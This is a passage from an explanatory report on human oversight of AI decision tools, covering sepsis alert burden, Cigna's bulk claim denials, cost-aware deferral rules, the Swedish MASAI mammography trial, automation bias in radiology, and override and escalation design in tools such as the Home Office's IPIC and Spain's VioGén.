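Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. The AUC is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 50% is no better than chance. Much of the gap came from definitions. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the clinician's intervention, so the model could get credit for predicting cases that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not clinically meaningful.

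The second version is clearly better. The multicentre validation compared both versions at four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. When each hospital stay was counted once, the new model produced about four to eight alerts for each correct one, compared with about seven to 14 for the old model. The score threshold needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold that suits one hospital may produce too many alerts at another or miss many of its patients with sepsis. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

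Counting each stay once understates the burden on staff, who may get several alerts about one patient. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold, and called it correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. At Tufts, there were about seven alerts for each correct one when each stay was counted once, and about 25 when every alert was counted. A hospital that plans its staffing around the first number may allow for less than a third of the work.

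Alerts can be useful even when they impose a heavy burden. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two randomised studies of working systems. In an emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

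The evidence on deaths is weaker. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which emergency departments with sepsis alerts had about 19% lower mortality. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. However, response times weren't randomized. A ward with spare nurses may answer alerts faster and also give better care in general, so adequate staffing could explain part of the alerts' apparent benefit.

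Few of these studies show how much staff time the alerts take. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* found that the literature does not consistently address whether staff can manage the alert burden. A study of general wards in Korea, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, did not directly measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts. It found shorter times from alert to treatment, but the differences were not statistically significant. Without a record of who responded, it is hard to know whether the tool, the staffing or chance explains such a result.

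### Hurried checking and dull checking

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. These results show how people experience having too little time to check everything, but without a comparison group that had more time, the study could not measure how many more errors they miss as a result.

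Reviewing can be tedious even when the workload is light. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the load tolerable but the work repetitive, and they could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but their experience suggests that more time alone will not keep reviewers attentive.

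AI note-writing creates checking work that is easy to overlook when budgeting time. An ambient digital scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge early studies in which clinicians with scribes spent less time on notes, but argue that the scribe replaces writing with reviewing and editing, and that some of the work moves to other people.

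A clinician may notice an invented detail in a scribe's draft, but to notice a missing symptom she has to remember the conversation, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. If she misses the omission, a colleague who reads the note later is even less able to correct it because they were not in the room. A scribe can also record something the clinician only considered as if it had been agreed, and a secretary or another doctor then has to work out which it was.

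Suppose a clinician sees 20 patients a day and takes six minutes to write each note but only two to check a draft, which saves her 80 minutes. If one note in five takes a colleague ten minutes to clarify, half of that saving is lost, though her own timesheet still shows all 80 minutes. If the clinic uses the 80 minutes to book more patients, she will be under pressure to check each draft faster. These figures are hypothetical. Preston and colleagues measure no checking times in their viewpoint article, but their objection to counting only the minutes spent on the first draft is sound.

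### Bulk denials at Cigna

Reviewers can get through almost any number of cases if they check each one briefly enough. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each denial.

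The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or treatment. According to former employees, the doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. A monthly scorecard recorded how many of these cases each doctor had handled.

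One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than denying it. Signing denials in bulk removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

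Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, without AI or an algorithm, to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost procedures. It also said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that most patients whose claims it denies pay nothing extra. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in Becker's Payer Issues, cites the company as saying that a physician individually reviews each claim with a mismatched code and gets no more than 50 at a time.

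Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor can carelessly sign the output of either a lookup table or a neural network. The 94% figure covers only claims that no doctor needed to see, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors handled the rest. Cigna says its doctors review claims individually, but its former doctors and Alan Muney, the executive who led the team that built the system, contradict this. A limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't resolve the dispute, because it sets no minimum time for reading them.

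The courts have not resolved the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but allowed them to amend those claims. He let some plaintiffs proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, which Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had broken federal benefits law. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

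### Keeping the work within capacity

The most direct remedy for overload is a cap on the number of cases per shift. If each check takes six minutes and a shift has 360 usable minutes, the cap would be 60 cases per reviewer, or 48 if the deployer keeps load at 80% so that queues stay short. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day. Even a very generous cap would have prevented this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends a quota per shift, realistic review times and breaks after demanding decisions, but it reports no tests of these measures.

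Protected time means that reviewers do nothing else while they review. Preston and colleagues say organisations should decide when clinicians check AI notes and how much time they get for it. This too is a recommendation, with indirect support from the evidence on patent examiners. A clinic could reserve ten minutes after every fifth consultation, while the conversations are still fresh, instead of leaving all the notes until evening.

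Researchers have tested alert design more thoroughly, though partly in simulations. The multicentre sepsis study simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. At Tufts, the same eight-hour silence lowered the model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct alert. The drop in AUC may exaggerate the danger, since a nurse who has already had one alert may watch the patient more closely. Still, a hospital would be unwise to silence alerts for a fixed period without checking which later ones it loses.

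Better evidence supports sending the alert to another person who can act on it. The randomised study in the emergency department tested the alert together with the pharmacist's message. The combination worked, but the study cannot show how much each part contributed. Hospitals can also measure the alert burden before clinicians receive any alerts. Tufts ran the Epic model without showing clinicians the scores, and could count the alerts that a given threshold would have produced.

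When a deployer adds a task, it should remove an old one of about the same size. Otherwise, staff on a ward with no spare time will take the minutes from some other task that nobody chose to cut. For example, when the four health systems in the multicentre study adopted the second Epic model, they let it trigger the alerts and ran the first model only in the background, so staff did not have to answer both. The study did not test whether this improved anyone's attention.

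Finally, the deployer needs a rule for cases that exceed capacity. It can send fewer cases to people. For institutions that accept work from anyone, Naito proposes capping the total load that enters review. The institution would estimate each submission's load from countable features, such as pages and references, and make submissions wait once the cap is reached. In Naito's simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But the simulations rest on assumed values, and most of them lost the advantage if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

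An overflow rule also determines who is worse off because of the shortage. Cigna used to pay small claims unread, at its own expense, when review was too expensive. When Britain's welfare department pauses a flagged advance until a caseworker is free, the claimant goes without money. A patient with suspected sepsis cannot wait, so a hospital has to call in more staff or raise the alert threshold and accept more missed cases. If the deployer makes no rule, each reviewer has to decide alone which checks to shorten, and every case will still be recorded as reviewed.

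## Which cases go to people, and in what order

When reviewers cannot check every case properly, the deployer has to choose which cases they see. Britain's welfare department uses a risk threshold for benefit advances, but a high risk score does not show that a person would decide the case better than the system. A good deferral rule also considers how often the reviewer is wrong and how much time she needs.

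### A price for the reviewer's time

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) sets out a standard rule: a case goes to a person if the AI's expected loss is larger than the person's. The AI's expected loss is its probability of error multiplied by the cost of an error. The person's is calculated the same way, plus the cost of her time. In simplified form, the rule is to defer when *r·c > h·c + λ·t*, where *r* is the AI's probability of error, *h* is the person's, *c* is the cost of an error, *t* is the length of a review in minutes and *λ* is the cost of a minute of the person's time.

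If the rule sends reviewers more cases than they can handle, the deployer raises *λ* until the load fits their capacity. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), which is about allocating treatments rather than AI, interprets a similar parameter as the value of slightly relaxing the budget. In deferral, *λ* is then roughly what one more minute of review would save, which the deployer can compare with the cost of hiring.

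Suppose three benefit claims arrive when a reviewer has six minutes left, and each takes six minutes to review.

| Claim | AI's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of an error | AI's expected loss | Person's expected loss | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | £100 | £30 | £25 | £5 |
| B | 10% | 4% | £400 | £40 | £16 | £24 |
| C | 4% | 1% | £1,000 | £40 | £10 | £30 |

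If her time is free, all three claims go to her and take 18 minutes. At £1 a minute, a review costs £6, which is more than it would save on claim A, so she reviews only the other two and her load falls to 12 minutes. At £4.50 a minute, a review costs £27 and only claim C still goes to her. Reviewing it reduces the expected loss on the three claims from £110 to £80. Sending her only claim A, where the AI is least certain, would have reduced the loss only to £105, because she is nearly as likely as the AI to get that claim wrong.

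The rule also sets a different threshold for each kind of error. Suppose a review costs £5, the reviewer is always right, a missed case of sepsis costs £500 and a false alarm costs £50. A "no sepsis" output should then go to the reviewer if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "sepsis" output only if that chance exceeds 10%. A single confidence threshold for both would send her too many "sepsis" outputs or too few "no sepsis" outputs.

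Extra review capacity brings diminishing returns. In the example, the first review saves £30, the second £24 and the third £5. If a person would do worse than the AI on a case, the rule leaves it with the AI even when reviewers are idle.

A fixed penalty for deferring a case to an expert suits a steady flow of cases. When queues build up, each deferred case also delays those behind it, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) varies the penalty with the experts' workload.

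Most tests of these methods have been run on datasets rather than in working offices. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) tests a method that distributes fraud cases within teams of nine analysts, each with a workload limit. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. But the analysts were simulated, so they did not tire, hurry or change their habits when their caseload changed.

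### Where the rule goes wrong

The calculation depends on calibrated probabilities: about 4% of the outputs given a 4% chance of error should be wrong. If the system gave claim C a 1% chance of error instead of 4%, the AI's expected loss would appear to be £10, the same as the person's. The claim would then stay with the AI, even though reviewing it would save the most money.

A software update can also change what a score means. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of a mammography system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. That is an improvement, but a clinic that keeps the same threshold after an update may unintentionally send different women to a second reader.

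Unfamiliar cases are harder to guard against. The deployer estimates error rates from past cases, so the AI may give a confident wrong answer about a new type of fraud, or about a patient from a group missing from the data, and the case may never reach a person. If people see only the deferred cases, the deployer also learns little about errors in the rest. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise handle takes some of their time but can reveal such errors.

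The reviewer's own error rate may change too. The deployer has probably measured it on an ordinary mix of cases, whereas deferral gives the reviewer mostly difficult or suspicious ones. She may become more alert because problems are no longer rare, or she may tire, need longer for each case and lose practice on easy ones. Even if her chance of error on claims like C rose only from 1% to 2%, review would save £20 instead of £30, and her six minutes would be better spent on claim B.

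### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used a risk score to decide how many people would read each mammogram. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

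In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. Examinations that the software failed to score got the standard double reading.

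Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results, on interval cancers, in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

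| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. This is strong evidence that the AI-supported arrangement worked at least as well as two unaided readers in this programme.

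The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did, but it did not show that AI support lowers the rate. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The university's description of "12 per cent fewer" therefore suggests a stronger result than the trial found.

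Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the extra in situ cancers of the most common type, ductal carcinoma, was low-grade, which makes heavy overdiagnosis less likely but does not rule it out.

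The researchers hoped that low scores would make radiologists more reluctant to recall healthy women and that high scores would make them search harder. The radiologists did not always follow the scores. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. False reassurance from low scores remains a risk, but the higher overall sensitivity suggests that the benefits outweighed it.

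MASAI tested triage, visible scores and marks shown late together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for leaving even low-risk cases to AI alone. It used one vendor's AI and one make of mammography machine. The radiologists, two of whom were also researchers on the trial, knew which group each mammogram came from.

Other kinds of work also differ from breast screening in ways that matter here. The Swedish programme had two readers for each case and could remove one, but a benefit claim often has only one caseworker. Researchers could count missed cancers because they usually become apparent later and enter a registry. If a wrongly refused claimant gives up, the error may never be recorded. A woman whose cancer is missed may also have another chance at her next screening, while sepsis has to be caught within hours.

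### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) gives a less favourable picture of people working with AI. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read past chest X-ray cases from Stanford's health system. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. They treated the majority view of five experienced chest radiologists, based on their average estimate, as the correct answer.

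The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When they saw its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines benefits and harms. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been correctly confident that nothing was wrong. More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse, so the radiologists must have been doing a poor job of combining the AI's predictions with their own judgments.

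Agarwal and colleagues model a radiologist's final log-odds as *b* times the evidence from the AI plus *d* times her own log-odds. An ideal reasoner would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

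Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3.9 and moves up to 79%, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI's estimate probably reflects the same shadow she has already seen, in which case its lower estimate may well be a reason to move down. With *b* at 0.26, she moves up to only 59%, so giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from counting the same evidence twice.

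This is compatible with the automation bias in the mammography experiments, because radiologists can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong.

The researchers then asked whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. For one lung finding, airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs much more, a radiologist should take about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division that minimised errors also saved about $5 per case compared with having unaided radiologists read everything.

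When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's reading, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better without its prediction. These results support assigning a case wholly to the AI if its confidence is well founded and the professional has little to add, and wholly to the professional if the AI is uncertain and she has other evidence.

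This conclusion has limits. The correct answers were expert opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, and the calculation treated each condition separately. The AI dates from 2019 and used only the image, so people might have a smaller advantage over a current system that also used the clinical history. If radiologists learned to combine their own opinions with the AI's properly, many more cases would be best decided by a person with AI. In MASAI, radiologists worked with the software for up to 20 months and found out what happened to the women they recalled. The increase in cancers found was larger in the full trial than among the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that experience with the tool may partly explain this.

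### Who judges first

When a person and an AI both examine a case, the deployer must also choose which goes first. If the AI does, the professional knows where to look, but she may start from a wrong answer. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without AI.

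Wrong advice can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which inexperienced mammogram readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the AI tends to make mistakes on harder cases.

The obvious precaution is to have the person judge first. The software can enforce this by withholding its output until she has recorded an answer, whereas MASAI relied on instructions. The recorded answer also lets the deployer check later whether the AI led her to correct a mistake or abandon a sound decision.

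One experiment suggests that reading a case before seeing the AI's recommendation gives limited protection against wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they made their own reading first, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two measures aren't quite equivalent, since the 36.1% may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

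The child-welfare teams in Douglas County, by contrast, almost never changed their initial view because of a high risk score. So people can hold a first judgement much more firmly in one setting than in another. The radiologists may have trusted the AI to detect something they had missed, while the caseworkers thought the score left out what mattered.

In one of the chest X-ray experiment's three designs, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then the same patients with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. However, the radiologists also got a second look at each image, so the design did not isolate the effect of requiring an initial judgement.

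Forcing a first judgement also limits how much time AI can save. If the professional does a full reading before she sees the output, the AI cannot shorten that reading, and any work she does afterwards is extra. MASAI saved work by removing the second reader from most cases, not by making each reading faster. A hurried reviewer can also enter any answer just to see the AI's. Requiring a first judgement will probably work best on a limited number of important cases, with enough time for each.

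In a third arrangement, a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person settles disagreements. Suppose ten of 1,000 women have cancer, and a radiologist and an AI each find 70% of the cancers and wrongly flag 3% of the healthy women. If their errors are independent, the share of cancers that both miss is only 9%. They disagree on 62 women, whose cases go to a second radiologist. Now suppose that seeing the AI's result first makes the first radiologist miss 60% of the cancers the AI missed, rather than 30%. The share that both miss then doubles to 18%.

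The errors are not fully independent, because both readings use the same image, and the second radiologist may dismiss a cancer that one of the readings found. Still, the arrangement has done well in screening. Karin Dembrower and colleagues in Stockholm found that one radiologist plus AI performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives, according to AuntMinnie. Hernström and colleagues cite two prospective studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which a single reader with AI detected 4–5% more cancers than double reading. Replacing one of two readers with AI halves the radiologists' first-round readings, though settling disagreements uses up some of the time saved.

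AI can also check decisions people have already made. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Dembrower's team tested this approach. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if both had cleared it. This found more cancers than conventional double reading. Because the radiologists did not see the AI's output during their own reading, a wrong output could not mislead them at that stage. But a later check adds work instead of saving it, so it suits tasks in which a missed case is serious and the deployer has staff to follow up the alerts. The first readers could also become less careful if they expect the software to catch what they miss.

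### Whether explanations help

Explanations could make it harder for a professional to see when the AI is wrong, though deployers often hope for the opposite. For example, a coloured area on a scan may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

Pesapane's experiment tested this by adding heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. Radiologists followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations when they had heatmaps, although AuntMinnieEurope warns in its headline that AI can make an error "more persuasive". The share they followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's advice came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% with AI first. A statistical model that adjusted for other factors also found a reduction, but its estimate for the AI-first cases implies a smaller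 one, from 36% to about 24%.

The benefit may well be smaller in a clinic. All six radiologists saw the heatmaps in their third and last session, after they had used the AI on the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also created the errors by changing the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the original model, they may have visibly contradicted the altered advice. When a real model makes an error, its heatmap may highlight the feature that caused the error, and would then agree with the wrong recommendation.

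Other experiments found less benefit for hard decisions, where people need it most. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, tested lay people on simple tasks and found that they relied too heavily on wrong AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. Explanations showing which features influenced the output reduced this overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. To use such an explanation, a person has to know enough about the right answer to see what is wrong with the explanation.

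This is a problem for deferral, which tends to send people the hard cases. If the reviewer also gets the AI's recommendation, she sees it in the cases where she is least able to judge whether it is right, and an explanation may not help her much. Zhang's interviews and design studies with airline pilots suggest a different kind of support. When a flight has to divert, for example, the software can first help the pilot gather and compare information about possible airports, then give its own recommendation only towards the end.

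## How professionals override, escalate and stop the system

A reviewer who sees that a recommendation is wrong can override it, escalate the disagreement or ask for the system to be stopped, depending on how widespread the problem is.

### Three levels of challenge

The table sets out one workable arrangement. The time limits are illustrative, and each deployer would have to fit them to its own cases.

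| | Override | Escalation | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The professional deciding the case | She or a colleague who disagrees with her | Any professional may ask, and a named manager on duty decides |
| What goes on record | The recommendation, her decision and a short reason | Both views and the evidence for each | The suspected fault, the time and the cases it may affect |
| Who must answer | Nobody beforehand, though someone checks a sample later | A named senior colleague | The manager, then the team that runs the system |
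| By when | It takes effect at once | 15 minutes for suspected sepsis, one working day for a benefit payment | One hour for the decision to pause |
| The case meanwhile | Follows her decision | Gets whichever option does less harm if it proves wrong | Goes through a manual procedure prepared in advance |

An override should not need anyone's approval, because a professional who has to ask first is escalating. Escalation takes longer, so the deployer has to decide what happens to the patient or claimant in the meantime. If two clinicians disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, taking blood and watching the patient closely will do little harm whoever is right. Paying a disputed benefit advance puts some money at risk, while withholding it may leave the claimant with nothing to live on.

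The deployer also needs a rule for escalations that nobody answers in time. If the AI's recommendation stands by default, a busy manager can defeat every challenge by ignoring it. It is safer to let the professional's judgement stand, or to pass the escalation automatically to the next person on a list.

Deciding to stop the system is different because it depends on a pattern that no single professional may be able to see. Suppose a faulty update produces 60 false alerts in a day, and 20 nurses each dismiss three. None of them notices anything odd, because they all dismiss a few false alerts on every shift. Only someone who sees all 60 overrides together has reason to suspect a fault. Similarly, child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County often made sensible decisions despite wrong scores, but correcting one case at a time did not repair the database queries that produced the errors.

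Switching off a sepsis alert everywhere because it has begun to misfire on one ward could harm more patients than the fault does, since the alert may still be finding most of the cases on other wards. The manager should therefore be able to pause the system for one ward or one type of case. Someone also has to review the decisions staff made while the fault was present, because a stop protects only later cases.

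### When rejecting takes more justification than accepting

Professionals may have the right to override and still seldom use it, because overriding requires more of them than accepting the software's recommendation. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which suggests people whom staff should consider for a particular immigration action. It selects cases using rules the ministry wrote and lists them in order of priority. The ministry disclosed how staff use the tool only after the campaign group Privacy International had spent a year making freedom-of-information requests.

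The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), one of the disclosed documents, is a user guide for the teams that handle reporting and offender management. An officer can accept a recommendation, reject it or place it on hold. She accepts by selecting that option and confirming, but to reject she must also tick at least one reason from a list. If none fits, she must tick "reason not listed" and write an explanation in a text box. Otherwise the box is optional, although the guide calls filling it in "desirable".

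Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that requiring officials to explain rejections but not acceptances pushes them towards accepting the system's recommendations. It adds that officials have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, so a mistaken acceptance is harder to undo. Privacy International asks what would prevent officials with heavy targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations.

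The ministry told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection and freedom-of-information law, that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records both statements.

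That last point weakens the complaint about effort. The user guide reminds officers who accept a case to book the action in a separate system, so accepting may well take longer than rejecting. The guide also tells them to read the notes in the casework system before making any decision, and an extra tick adds very little to that work. Privacy International also slightly overstates its case, because a rejection needs a written explanation only when no listed reason fits.

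Officers still have to justify rejections more than acceptances. Booking an action is routine, but giving a reason for a rejection creates a record that a manager could question. An officer who accepts without reading the notes leaves no comparable record. The ministry's statement about targets doesn't resolve this, because the ministry may have no target for the share of acceptances and still expect staff to complete a certain number of cases.

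The strongest evidence would be the share of recommendations that staff reject, and how often they are right to do so. Neither the ministry's reply nor Privacy International's analysis gives these figures. The ICO accepted the ministry's description of IPIC, but it was ruling on whether the ministry could withhold parts of the documents. It relied on the user guides and did not examine how officers behave.

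In August 2025 Privacy International raised human review more directly with the same regulator, in a complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which the ministry uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Some decisions may then be solely automated in practice, which British data protection law restricts.

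IPIC also shows how one level of challenge can occur without the others. Rejection is an override. Placing a case on hold pauses it, but this becomes escalation only if somebody with authority takes the case up. According to the ministry's reply to a freedom-of-information request, quoted by the ICO, the ministry relies on a yearly check of all data and rules, using random samples, to find faults in the rules. A faulty rule introduced just after one check could therefore stay in use for almost a year, unless officers' rejections led someone to look sooner.

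### Making the effort more equal

The simplest remedy is to make rejection quick. Suppose staff reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations and must give a written reason only for rejections. If each reason takes two minutes to write, they spend 100 minutes on them. Selecting a reason code in ten seconds instead would reduce the total to just over eight minutes.

A hurried officer may pick the first code on the list, and codes cover only the kinds of error that the designers expected. In IPIC, an officer can report an expected error by ticking a box but has to write an explanation for an unexpected one, even though unexpected errors are the ones the deployer most needs to hear about. A better form might include an option such as "looks wrong, reason unclear" and leave the follow-up to someone else.

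The deployer can also ask for reasons for some acceptances. If staff had to justify one acceptance in 20, they would spend another 95 minutes writing. Rejecting would still take much more effort than accepting, because an acceptance would take six seconds of writing on average and a rejection two minutes. The main benefit would be that an officer could no longer count on going unnoticed when she accepts a recommendation without reading it. Her reasons may be worth little if she can write "agree with recommendation" every time, so the form should ask which evidence she relied on.

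A fairer version picks the cases at random before the officer decides and asks for a written reason whatever her decision, so neither answer saves her any writing. The deployer can then compare the rejection rate in these cases with the rate in the rest. If officers reject 8% of 1,000 such cases but only 5% of 19,000 others, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it might arise because having to write a reason makes officers look more carefully, but that would also be a sign that ordinary review is too shallow.

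None of these remedies works if the officer has no time to read the file. They remove a reason for accepting a recommendation she already doubts, but they do not help her recognize when to doubt one.

### Spain's VioGén and the 95% figure

Police in Spain have used a risk score for domestic violence since 2007, and it has become a standard example of a system that professionals can override but rarely do. The interior ministry's system, VioGén, helps officers decide how to protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes how it works. An officer marks 35 indicators, such as threats or the use of weapons, as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five levels of risk: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme.

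Each level has its own protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment, from 72 hours at the extreme level to 60 days at the low one. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. According to Eticas, they left it unchanged in 95% of cases.

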